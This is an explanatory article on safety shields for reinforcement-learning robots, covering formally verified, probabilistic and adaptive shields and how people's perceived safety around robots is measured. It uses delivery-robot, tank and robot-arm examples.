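# Safety shields shaped by human feedback: verified safety and perceived safety in reinforcement learning

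## Learned policies, shields and three meanings of safety

A safety shield blocks or replaces the unsafe actions of a robot or software agent that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. Most shields enforce a formal rule, such as "never touch a person", and their designers can prove that the rule holds. A smaller line of research adjusts the shield according to what people judge to be safe.

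The two approaches can disagree about whether a robot is safe. A delivery robot in an office corridor might have a shield with a correct proof that it will never hit anyone, yet drive fast and pass people with only a foot to spare, so they step into doorways when they hear it coming. The robot meets the engineers' definition of safety but not that of the people in the corridor. Can one shield satisfy both groups, and if not, whose definition should take priority?

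People do step aside in this way. In *No Need for Speed?*, Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) drove a remote-controlled delivery robot down a corridor towards people at seven speeds, from 1 to 7 miles per hour, and asked them to step through an open door beside them once the robot felt too close. People stepped away when the robot was about 1.5 metres away at the slowest speed and about 4.6 metres away at the fastest. Their average rating of how safe the robot made them feel fell from 6.3 to 2.6 on a seven-point scale between those speeds. The live study was small (26 people according to the paper's main text, 11 according to its abstract), but a larger video version found the same trend.

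### How a robot learns to act, and why that can be dangerous

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, is in some state at each moment. For the delivery robot, the state includes its own position and speed and those of the people nearby. The agent takes an action, such as a speed and steering command, and receives a new state and a reward. The reward is a number that the designer sets to be high when things go well, for example +10 for a delivered parcel and −0.1 for every second on the way. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a rollout is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. The agent learns by adjusting its policy over many rollouts to increase the expected total reward.

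The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

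$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step $t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone on a grid, with a wind from the south-west. Next to one of the buildings, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability $p$. With probability $1-p$ the wind carries it north-east instead, into the building. So the agent controls its action but not the outcome.

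On a small grid, the policy can be a table with one row per cell. A table is impractical for a laser scanner with even 20 beams, each rounded to ten possible distances, because it would need $10^{20}$ rows. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the readings as input and outputs an action. The network usually gives sensible outputs for readings that never came up in training, but nobody can look up what the robot will do in each situation, as they could with a table.

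A reinforcement learning agent has little information about an action's consequences before trying it, so it has to explore, and some of what it tries will do damage. A penalty for collisions does not prevent the first one, because the agent learns about the penalty by colliding. Dawood's *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators* lists the risk of damage to the robot and its surroundings among the main barriers to using reinforcement learning in robotics. It also lists the large amount of interaction the method needs, which increases the risk of damage.

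Engineers can avoid much of this by training in simulation, where a collision harms nobody. The finished policy can still be dangerous, even when the learning succeeds. Suppose a shortcut through a crowd saves the robot time worth 2 points but carries a 1% risk of a collision, for which the penalty is 100 points. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortcut every time and hits somebody about once in a hundred trips. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 points, the robot will avoid this shortcut but still take a similar one with a 0.1% risk. In a small simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings, with a relatively high risk of hitting one, even though it received a penalty for crashing.

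Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, points out that the place where a robot works differs from its simulation and may change again after deployment. He also lists a rather different problem, that people might not perceive the policy as safe, which can happen even if the robot never malfunctions.

### What a shield does

Changing the reward, or adding a separate cost with a limit on it, leaves safety dependent on what the agent has learned. A shield constrains the actions themselves, during both training and use. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions in each state, and the agent picks from the list. A post-shield checks the action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if it is unsafe. In the basic version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the substitute is a safe action fixed in advance. If the agent ranks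 its options, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one instead. Either kind of shield has to look further than the next instant, since a robot may be moving too fast to stop well before it hits a wall. *Shields*, a set of lecture slides from Utrecht University, describes a shield as looking ahead to check whether an action now must lead to a violation later. Designers also want the shield to interfere as little as possible. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a minimally interfering shield as one that disables or replaces an action only when executing it would make the required outcome impossible to guarantee. To identify these actions, the designer needs a formal specification of what must never happen and a model of the environment.

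### Objective, normative and perceived safety

The engineers and the people in the corridor mean different things by "safe". In *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Linard separates three meanings. Objective safety is the record of harm in real use. Normative safety means following the standards and best practices meant to reduce risk. Perceived safety is a person's judgement of the risk. If a manufacturer adds a sensor to a vehicle to prevent collisions, fitting the sensor is a matter of normative safety. Counting accidents with and without it measures objective safety, and asking whether people trust the vehicle to stop measures perceived safety. Linard calls normative safety the engineer's attempt, and holds that its success can be judged only by the other two. That seems right for the accident count. For perceived safety,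 success has to mean that people feel safe, which is a separate goal from having fewer accidents.

Road engineers use much the same distinction. The US Federal Highway Administration's primer, *Foundations of Road Safety*, takes the terms "nominal" and "substantive" safety from the researcher Ezra Hauer. A road is nominally safe if it meets the design standards, and substantively safe if it has fewer crashes than expected. A road can be safe in either sense without the other. For example, when the standards change, it can become nominally unsafe even if its crash record stays the same. Nominal safety is also yes-or-no, unlike a crash record, which varies by degree.

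FHWA also considers perceived safety, which crash data do not capture well. Pedestrians who think a junction is dangerous may cross in the middle of the block instead. This makes the record of harm harder to interpret, because a junction that frightens people away can have few crashes.

The same could be true of a robot that people have to dodge. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, studied the six-wheeled robots that deliver food on the campus of Northern Arizona University at four miles per hour. They studied objective safety and comfort separately. For objective safety, they filmed ten sites and measured near misses by the time between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. Encounters tended to be more severe when the robot crossed a person's path, and often the pedestrian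 or cyclist took evasive action. Counting only collisions would have made the robot look safer than it was, because it would have left out accidents that the people around it prevented. For comfort, they showed people on campus filmed encounters and asked how comfortable they would be. People who had previously changed their route because of the robots were less comfortable with having to dodge one.

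There were few rules against which to check the robots' normative safety. Gehrke and colleagues found few city or state codes on the robots' brakes, lights, size or duty to yield. Britain has no national framework, according to Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale*, a campaign page that asks councils to keep delivery robots off pavements. The page also reports that half of Britons would not allow the robots there. Living Streets is an interested party and gives no details of the survey, and people can object to the robots for reasons other than danger.

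Verified safety means a proof that the specification holds given a model of the environment. It is a strict form of normative safety, with the specification as the standard. It is strict because a proof covers every run that the model allows, while an inspector or a test driver sees only a sample of situations. But the proof shows only that the system meets the specification within the model, and people wrote both. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an object correctly.

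The choice of rule matters as much as the model. Safety standards have traditionally focused on physical harm, as *Foundations for the psychological safety of human and autonomous vehicles interaction* (2024) notes for self-driving vehicles. In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) argue that physical safety is necessary for safe interaction with a robot but not sufficient. A robot that frightens people also changes where they walk, which can get them hurt, so fear matters to safety even if this use of "safe" perhaps stretches the word to cover comfort.

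The corridor robot is again a useful example, here with invented figures. Its specification is that it must never touch a person while it is moving. The proof is sound and the robot has never broken this rule, so its safety is verified. In its first year, two people twist an ankle jumping out of its way, but the hand-pushed trolleys it replaced injured five people a year. Its objective safety is therefore imperfect but better than that of the trolleys. The staff still want the trolleys back, and they rate the robot 2.6 out of 7 for how safe it makes them feel.

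### The complaint against worst-case proofs

In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) argue that formal verification usually restricts the robot too much because it assumes a hostile environment. They propose aiming for perceived safety instead, using a shield whose strictness depends on people's feedback about example rollouts.

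How much a proof restricts the robot depends heavily on what it assumes about people, and the corridor is simple enough to work this out. Let the robot drive at speed $v$ and brake at rate $b$, and let a person be able to step sideways at any moment at a speed of up to $u$. The robot needs $v/b$ seconds to stop, and in that time the person can cover a distance of $uv/b$. Ignoring reaction time, the robot must therefore keep a sideways gap of at least

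$$d = \frac{uv}{b}$$

to guarantee that it never touches anyone while moving. At 3 metres per second (about the top speed in the experiment by Song and colleagues), with brakes that take off 3 metres per second every second and a person who can sidestep at 1 metre per second, the gap has to be 1 metre.

Their corridor was 2.1 metres wide. If a person half a metre wide walks down the middle, a robot of the same width that hugs the wall passes with 0.3 metres between them. If the robot must allow for the person lunging at any moment, it can travel at no more than 0.9 metres per second, well below a normal walking pace of about 1.4. It has to slow down just as much for a colleague who has seen it coming and is standing still. Könighofer and colleagues accept that the adversarial view does not distinguish likely from improbable events and "may be overly conservative", but they defend it for applications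 where an absolute guarantee is essential.

If the proof instead assumes that people keep to their line, $u$ is zero and any gap is enough. The robot can then pass at full speed with its 0.3 metres to spare and still be verified as safe, even though it sends people into doorways.

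## How a formally verified shield is built and what it guarantees

The gap $uv/b$ applies only to a robot passing one person in a straight corridor. A shield has to cover every action in every state, and a computer can work out which actions are safe from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The standard procedure comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, in which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields for small grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and a hot-water tank.

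### From a rule to a game

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If $p$ is a statement that is true or false at each step, $\mathbf{X}p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, and $\mathbf{G}p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on. In the tank, the water level has to stay between 0 and 100 litres. The inlet valve must also keep any new position for three seconds, to limit wear. Most of the rule reads

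$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\,\wedge\,\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\,\wedge\,\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed}\big).$$

The last part means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A fourth part, left out here, applies the same rule to opening.

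The method accepts only rules of the type "something bad never happens", meaning that any run that breaks the rule does so irreparably within a finite number of steps. "Never touch a person while moving" and "deliver the parcel within 30 minutes" both qualify. "Deliver the parcel eventually" does not, because it is never too late to deliver it. A robot that never leaves its charging station obeys the rule about touching people, so correctness alone is a weak test of a shield.

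The second input is a model of the environment, which can be much coarser than the real environment. The tank model has an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second. It omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. The model must allow everything the real tank can do, but it may also allow things the real tank never does.

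The algorithm then combines the rule and the model into a game between the environment and the agent. On each turn, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the play ever breaks the rule. The game for the tank has 602 states.

The computer solves the safety game by working backwards, as Könighofer and colleagues describe. It starts with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state where the environment can respond to each of the agent's possible actions in a way that leads into the set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it inside the region whatever the environment does next. The shield permits all such actions and no others. Safety follows by induction, because the agent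 starts inside the winning region and no permitted action can take it out.

The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres and holds the valve open while the level is below 4 litres. Both numbers follow from the three-second rule. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank may gain 6 litres before the valve can close again, reaching 99. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen, leaving 1.

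### A robot that has to brake in time

A smaller example shows where conservativeness comes from. A robot moves along a corridor divided into cells, with an obstacle $d$ cells ahead. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per turn. On each turn it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves at the new speed. It crashes if $d$ reaches 0.

Suppose the robot is at speed 1 and the agent wants to accelerate. The robot moves two cells straight away. On the next turn the best it can do is slow to 1, which takes it one cell further, and on the turn after that it stops. It has used three cells, so it may accelerate only if $d$ is at least 4. If it accelerated at $d = 3$, nothing would happen at first. It would be one cell from the obstacle and touching nothing, but at speed 2, and no action could then prevent the crash. The backward search puts this state into the dangerous set on its first pass. (With a top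 speed of 3 there would be a second pass, because a robot three cells away at speed 3 can only brake into that same state.)

Suppose the obstacle is instead a person who may step one cell closer at the end of each turn. A person can always walk up to a parked robot, so contact counts as a violation only while the robot is moving. If all contact counted, the environment could win from every state, since this robot cannot reverse, and no shield would exist. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirement.

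If the robot accelerates to 2, the gap can now shrink by three cells, then by two more when the robot slows to 1. Then the robot stops, and contact no longer counts. The gap can shrink by five cells while the robot is moving, so the threshold rises from 4 to 6.

| Speed chosen for this turn | Smallest safe $d$, obstacle stands still | Smallest safe $d$, person may step closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
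| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

The shield blocks acceleration at a distance of 4 or 5 cells even if the person is standing still and nobody would have been harmed. It also keeps the robot from ever getting next to someone who stands still. The robot can move one cell from three cells away but may not move at all from two, so the recipient of a parcel has to walk up to it. If the model assumes people can move two cells per turn, the threshold for accelerating becomes 8. Each additional cell per turn raises the threshold by two, because the robot moves for two turns before it can stop.

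Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible relative to the model, so any conservativeness must come from the model. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk of breaking the rule, and no later action could remove that risk. For the acceleration at five cells, this is an environment where the person walks towards the robot. The robot may not actually be in that environment.

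One source of the shield's caution is the range of behaviour the model allows for other people. Another is the model's coarse grid. A person 5.9 cells away has to count as 5 cells away, because rounding up would be unsafe.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Pre-shields and post-shields rely on the same winning region and give the same guarantee. They differ in how they fit with the learning algorithm.

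A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and some popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm and can be added to a policy that has already been trained, but it makes it unclear which action should be credited with a reward. For example, if the agent in the corridor proposes a speed of 2 and the shield changes it to 1, the reward that follows could be credited to either speed. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the robot carried out.

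When the shield replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the agent's original proposal or giving it the same reward as the replacement. With the same reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Either way, the shield has to stay on the robot permanently, even after training.

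In the tests, a simulated car that had to drive round a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed. Without one, it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game, where the player controls a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and left the score about the same. Penalties for corrections hurt performance in one of the grid worlds, where the only agent to find the best path was the one that received no penalty and ranked three actions for the shield to choose from.

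### Probabilistic shields

Sometimes no action is safe against everything the environment might do, or the only safe action is for the agent to stay where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore models the environment as an opponent that moves at random with known probabilities, instead of a hostile one.

For each action $a$, the computer works out $\text{val}(a)$, the probability of an accident if the agent takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Let $\text{optval}$ be the lowest of these values among the available actions. The shield permits $a$ if

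$$\delta\cdot \text{val}(a)\le \text{optval},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\delta=1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing. At $\delta=0.5$ the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The number $\delta$ is a shield parameter, and the designer can change it while the robot is running without computing anything again.

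Because the rule is relative, the agent always has at least one permitted action, but the rule sets no upper limit on risk. With a $\delta$ of 0.5, it permits a risk of up to 2% when the safest action carries a 1% risk, and up to 60% when the safest action carries a 30% risk. If some action is perfectly safe, any $\delta$ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk.

Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the risk instead. This has its own weakness, which they illustrate with an agent that takes four steps and may run a total risk of at most 10%. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The shield permits B at the first step because taking A from then on keeps the total at 10%. If the agent survives, the shield permits B at the second step for the same reason, and so on. An agent that takes B every time has an accident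 with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, which breaks the specification even though the shield permitted every action. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, so Könighofer and colleagues accept the flaw.

The probabilities also cover only a limited number of steps, which Jansen and colleagues set at ten. Over unlimited time even a very rare accident becomes almost certain, so a probabilistic shield with no time limit would be nearly as strict as a worst-case one.

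They tested their shield on Pac-Man, after estimating the ghosts' behavior by observing them in smaller mazes. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of training games with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. The ghosts could surround Pac-Man in ways that the shield, which looked ten steps ahead, did not detect in time. In a simulated warehouse where forklifts share narrow aisles, the success rate rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. But 29% of the warehouse runs still failed, so the forklift was not verified in the sense that the tank was.

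Allowing a small risk can help the agent a lot. Könighofer and colleagues trained their drone with limits of 0, 3% and 5% on the chance of hitting a building within 20 steps. With a limit of 0, it took a longer route and ended with a lower reward. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone did, and it learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the drone with a limit of 0. Whether a 3% risk is acceptable depends on whether an accident would break a drone or injure a person.

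### Stopping an arm before a person is in reach

A robot arm moves continuously in six joints, so a designer cannot list its states as in the corridor. One alternative is a control barrier function, which a later section explains. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) instead uses reachability analysis, which computes all the space a body could occupy within a given time.

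The agent chooses a new target position for the arm five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second. On each cycle, it plans the next short movement followed by an emergency stop, and encloses the space the arm would sweep through in simple rounded shapes. It also encloses all the space the person could reach before the arm comes to rest. If the arm's shapes do not overlap the person's, the arm carries out the movement. If they do, the arm follows the emergency stop that the shield verified one cycle earlier. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified stop in reserve, so by induction it is never moving when a person touches it.

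The proof assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an international standard on machine safety, and that the sensors locate the person within a known margin of error. It also assumes that the motors follow the planned path exactly, though Thumm and Althoff point to a method for dropping this assumption.

Thumm and Althoff ran simulations using recorded movements of a person walking up to the table and working with a wrench. The arm hit the person in about 20% of runs without the shield and in none with it. It reached its target in about 65% of runs in both cases. About 10% of the shielded runs ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which they count as a "safe collision". Most of the remaining shielded runs ran out of time because the person was in the way.

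The shield made a bigger difference in a second experiment, where the person blocked the shortest path. The shielded agent learned to go round the person, but the unshielded agent never did and was still colliding in about a quarter of runs late in training. Collisions ended a run, so the shield gave the agent longer runs to learn from, which is a point in favour of strict proofs.

### Less restriction with a guarantee

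Better brakes and frequent checks shrink the forbidden zone without weakening any assumption about people, which is one answer to the objection that proofs restrict a robot too much. Thumm and Althoff's arm relies on a model of the person as pessimistic as the one in the corridor, but by their figures it brakes from its top joint speed to zero in a little over 0.2 seconds. In that time, a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers less than half a metre. With the gentler deceleration they set for ordinary movement, the stop would take about a second and the hand could cover 2 metres.

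Many shields, when they step in, hand control to a backup policy built only for safety, such as one that brakes and waits, which can greatly slow the robot's progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a planner that looks for a safe recovery action that also advances the task. This keeps the safety guarantee and wastes less of the robot's time on detours.

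The most ambitious reply is to let the model improve while the robot runs. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and it makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

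$$x+vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for $T$ seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. This applies the corridor calculation to continuous motion.

Now suppose that nobody knows exactly how well the brakes work. The real acceleration is $k$ times the commanded one, plus a constant $c$, and the designer has only rough limits for both. The shield must use the weakest braking rate that the limits allow, which is the lowest possible $k$ times $B$, minus the highest possible $c$. In an invented example where $B$ is 1 metre per second squared, $k$ is at least 0.5 and $c$ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 500 metres to stop. If measurements on the journey show that $k$ is at least 0.9 and $c$ at most 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and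 the distance falls to about 235 metres. The designer proves the shield correct once, for all values of the limits, and the running system only has to fill them in. Feng and colleagues require that a tighter limit can only make the shield more permissive, so a state that was safe under the old limits stays safe under the new ones.

Because the measurements are noisy, every new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a "safety budget" for the total chance of error, such as one in a million, and each update uses part of it. When too little remains, the system skips the update and keeps the old limit. The part of the system that decides which measurements to combine must not have access to their values, because it could then keep the favourable ones and discard the rest. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later cycle. These rules give a guarantee with a stated probability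 of failure, provided that the designer has described the noise correctly.

The robot in the corridor could use this adaptive approach to measure its own brakes and the grip of the floor, and so reduce the gap $uv/b$ by finding a better value for $b$. The person's speed $u$ is harder to bound. The unknowns in the train examples are fixed numbers, or a slope that depends only on the position along the track and changes gradually, but someone who has walked slowly for a minute may still jump sideways in the next second. Past observations can show that this is unlikely, which is useful for a probabilistic shield, but they do not give a firm upper limit. The adaptive approach therefore works best when the uncertainty is about the machine, and much of the conservativeness around people comes from uncertainty about how they will move.

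### A dynamic shield that gives up the proof

Some designs called "shields" gain flexibility by dropping the guarantee. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) presents one such design for navigation. The design starts from a conventional shield that plans a short path and requires every point on it to be further than a set distance from the nearest obstacles. When several obstacles are nearby, the planner often finds no path that meets this requirement.

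They therefore remove the requirement and add a penalty for closeness, equal to a weight divided by the distance to the obstacle. A second learning agent, the supervisor, is a neural network that adjusts these weights as the robot moves. It receives a large penalty when the robot collides or gets stuck, and a small one when the shield departs from the first agent's chosen action in open space. The planner can trade distance from an obstacle against other penalties, so no theorem rules out a collision. The supervisor learns to prevent collisions partly from those the robot has.

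In three simulated rooms with pillars and walls, the dynamic shield had almost no collisions over a million training steps, while some methods without this kind of shield had up to 200. The conventional shield had none, but it reached the fewest goals of all the methods in the two harder rooms.

Dawood and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their method encourages exploration "without compromising safety". Their main measure is the number of goals reached divided by the number of collisions, with zero collisions counted as one to avoid dividing by zero. A robot that reaches 1,000 goals with one collision therefore scores higher than a robot that reaches 900 with none. That trade may be sensible among pillars, but preventing that one collision is the reason for having a shield when a robot moves among people. The pillars and walls also stood still during each run, so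 we cannot tell from these tests how the method would perform around moving people.

### Obstacles in practice

Researchers have studied shields for years, but few people who train agents use them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to two barriers, the first of which is software. As far as they know, only their own program, Tempest, computes shields for environments with random events. Tempest ran from the command line, but most researchers work in Python, so users had to write the code to connect the two. Pranger and Könighofer's new library removes this barrier.

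The second barrier is building the model. Someone has to describe the environment in a specialised language, decide which details matter for safety, and write a function that turns each observation into a state of the model, for example by rounding a measured distance to a cell. A mistake in that function undermines every later step. Pranger and Könighofer automate this work for a family of grid worlds and name robot simulators as a future goal.

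Model size also limits shielding. The new library lists every state of the model, so it only works for small state spaces. The best shielding methods can handle billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but the 20-beam laser scanner described earlier has $10^{20}$ possible readings. The designer therefore has to simplify the model, and every safe simplification makes the shield a little more conservative.

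In their own tests, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% kept the number of falls small but not zero, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield permits the least risky one, so the limit does not hold in every state.

### What the proof depends on

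In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment ever does something that the model excludes, the game moves to a "paradise state" and counts as won by the agent. This is mathematically reasonable, since no shield can be correct in a world that its designer ruled out. For a robot, however, it means that the guarantee stops holding as soon as something happens that the model excludes. Thumm and Althoff's proof, for example, covers hands that move at up to 2 metres per second, and a punch is much faster. They could raise this limit, but the arm would then stop more often.

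A shield can also learn its model from experience, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). That shield significantly reduced the number of undesired actions during training but could not rule them out, because it starts with too little information about which actions are dangerous.

Even if the model is right, a sensing error of one cell can cause a collision. In the corridor, suppose the person is 5 cells away but the sensor reads 6. The shield lets the robot accelerate to 2, and the person steps forward, which leaves 2 cells between them. The robot brakes to 1, the person steps forward again, and they touch while the robot is still moving. A designer who knows this error is possible can raise the threshold to 7, just as Thumm and Althoff enlarge the space around the person. This restores the proof but makes the robot slower around everybody.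 No margin helps if the vision system misses the person altogether.

The guarantee also depends on the specification, which neither a better model nor a better sensor can correct. The corridor rule forbids only contact, so it lets the robot drive at top speed towards someone and brake at the last moment the table allows. To exclude this, the designer would have to add a minimum distance or a maximum speed to the rule. The algorithm will enforce any limit it is given, but it cannot determine which limit people would choose.

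## How perceived safety is measured and what affects it

To find the limits people would choose, a designer has to learn how safe they feel at different distances and speeds. Akalin and colleagues note in their taxonomy that there is no standard way to do this. In *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and found four kinds of measure: questionnaires, signals from the body, observed behaviour, and handheld devices that people operate while the robot moves. Many of the studies used only questionnaires, probably because they are cheap.

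### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the safety part of the Godspeed series, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate their own emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The last scale starts at the calm end, so the researcher has to reverse it before averaging the three.

None of the three scales mentions danger or the robot. By their scores, someone surprised by a ringing phone would seem to feel less safe, and someone bored beside a dangerous machine would seem to feel very safe.

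*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) used a longer version with eight five-point scales. Four describe how the person felt: insecure to secure, anxious to relaxed, uncomfortable to comfortable, and lacking control to in control. The other four describe the robot: threatening to safe, unfamiliar to familiar, unreliable to reliable, and scary to calming. The score is the average of all eight.

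This version includes some likely causes of feeling safe as well as the feeling itself. In an experiment by Akalin and colleagues, 27 people played a quiz with the humanoid robot Pepper. Perceived safety correlated with comfort (0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67), each measured with its own questionnaire. The researchers treat these as the main factors that influence perceived safety. But the safety questionnaire already contains scales for comfort, control and reliability, so some correlation would appear even if comfort, control and trust had no influence on perceived safety.

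*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) measures perceived danger by asking people about it directly. They answer 12 questions on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the score is the average of their answers.

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Affective states | How nervous, how anxious and how stressed did you feel? |
| Physical vulnerability | How exposed were you to injury, how serious could an injury have been, and how likely was the robot to hurt you? |
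| Ominousness | How menacing, how threatening and how intimidating was the robot? |
| Cognitive readiness | How alert, how vigilant and how cautious were you? |

Molan and colleagues started with 22 questions, which 340 people answered online after watching one of four videos. The answers fell into the four groups in the table, but the groups correlated strongly with each other (0.59 to 0.81), so people who felt nervous usually also found the robot menacing. The researchers then cut the list to 12 questions and tested it on 159 new people with new videos. A model with one general sense of danger plus four narrower components fit the answers best. It scored 5,154.5 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, against 5,176.0 for four separate feelings and 5,473.3 for a single one. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers agree with each other, was 0.95 out of 1.

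They then compared the scale with Godspeed. One group of 104 people ranked three videos by danger, and another of 124 ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better, with Akaike scores of 511.1 against 607.4 for danger and 600.4 against 732.3 for safety (lower is better). This was a fairly easy test because the videos differed so much. In one, a robot touches a girl's cheeks, and in another, a large arm turns a person upside down and launches them out of a chair. A shield designer needs to measure smaller differences, such as whether people feel safer when the robot passes at 1.3 metres than at 1 metre.

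In the last experiment, Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, walked towards 21 people and dropped a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. The average danger score rose by only 0.28 points, from 2.09 when Spot walked at 0.5 metres per second to 2.37 at 2 metres per second (p = 0.02). Molan and colleagues had expected a small difference because they had told the participants about the robot's obstacle avoidance, its limited range and the emergency stop.

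Researchers who need an answer after every run often use a single question, as Song and colleagues did in their corridor study. The two-loop method in the next section also relies on ratings of individual runs. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) uses a seven-point scale from "unsafe" to "overly safe". A single question is quick, but researchers have no other answers to check it against, and its wording matters more. "Overly safe" suggests that the robot was too cautious, yet it is the best possible score on this scale.

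People also respond differently to a robot in person than on video. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment by Woods and colleagues in which a robot brought a snack to a person seated at a table while somebody else watched on video. The seated people preferred the robot to approach from the front left or front right, but the viewers preferred it to come straight from the front.

### Handheld devices and signals from the body

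A rating given after a run doesn't show which moment caused the discomfort. Koay and colleagues had people report their comfort on a handheld device while a robot moved around them. They reported discomfort when the robot moved behind them, blocked their path or was on course to hit them. In some studies of self-driving cars, pedestrians hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. This is particularly useful to a designer, who can match the moment the person let go to the car's distance and speed. But the person has to keep paying attention to the button, which may be difficult while doing something else, such as carrying a parcel.

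Body signals can be measured without requiring the person's attention. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so brief peaks in conductance show moments of arousal. Stress also changes the heart rate and makes the intervals between beats less variable. People cannot easily fake these signals, but fear and excitement can both produce them. Rubagotti and colleagues describe work by Kulić and Croft, who could at first estimate how strongly people reacted to a robot arm but not whether the reaction was pleasant. They had used the frowning muscle to judge pleasantness, but it was uninformative when the stimulus was a moving robot. They were later able to estimate pleasantness with a model fitted to each person.

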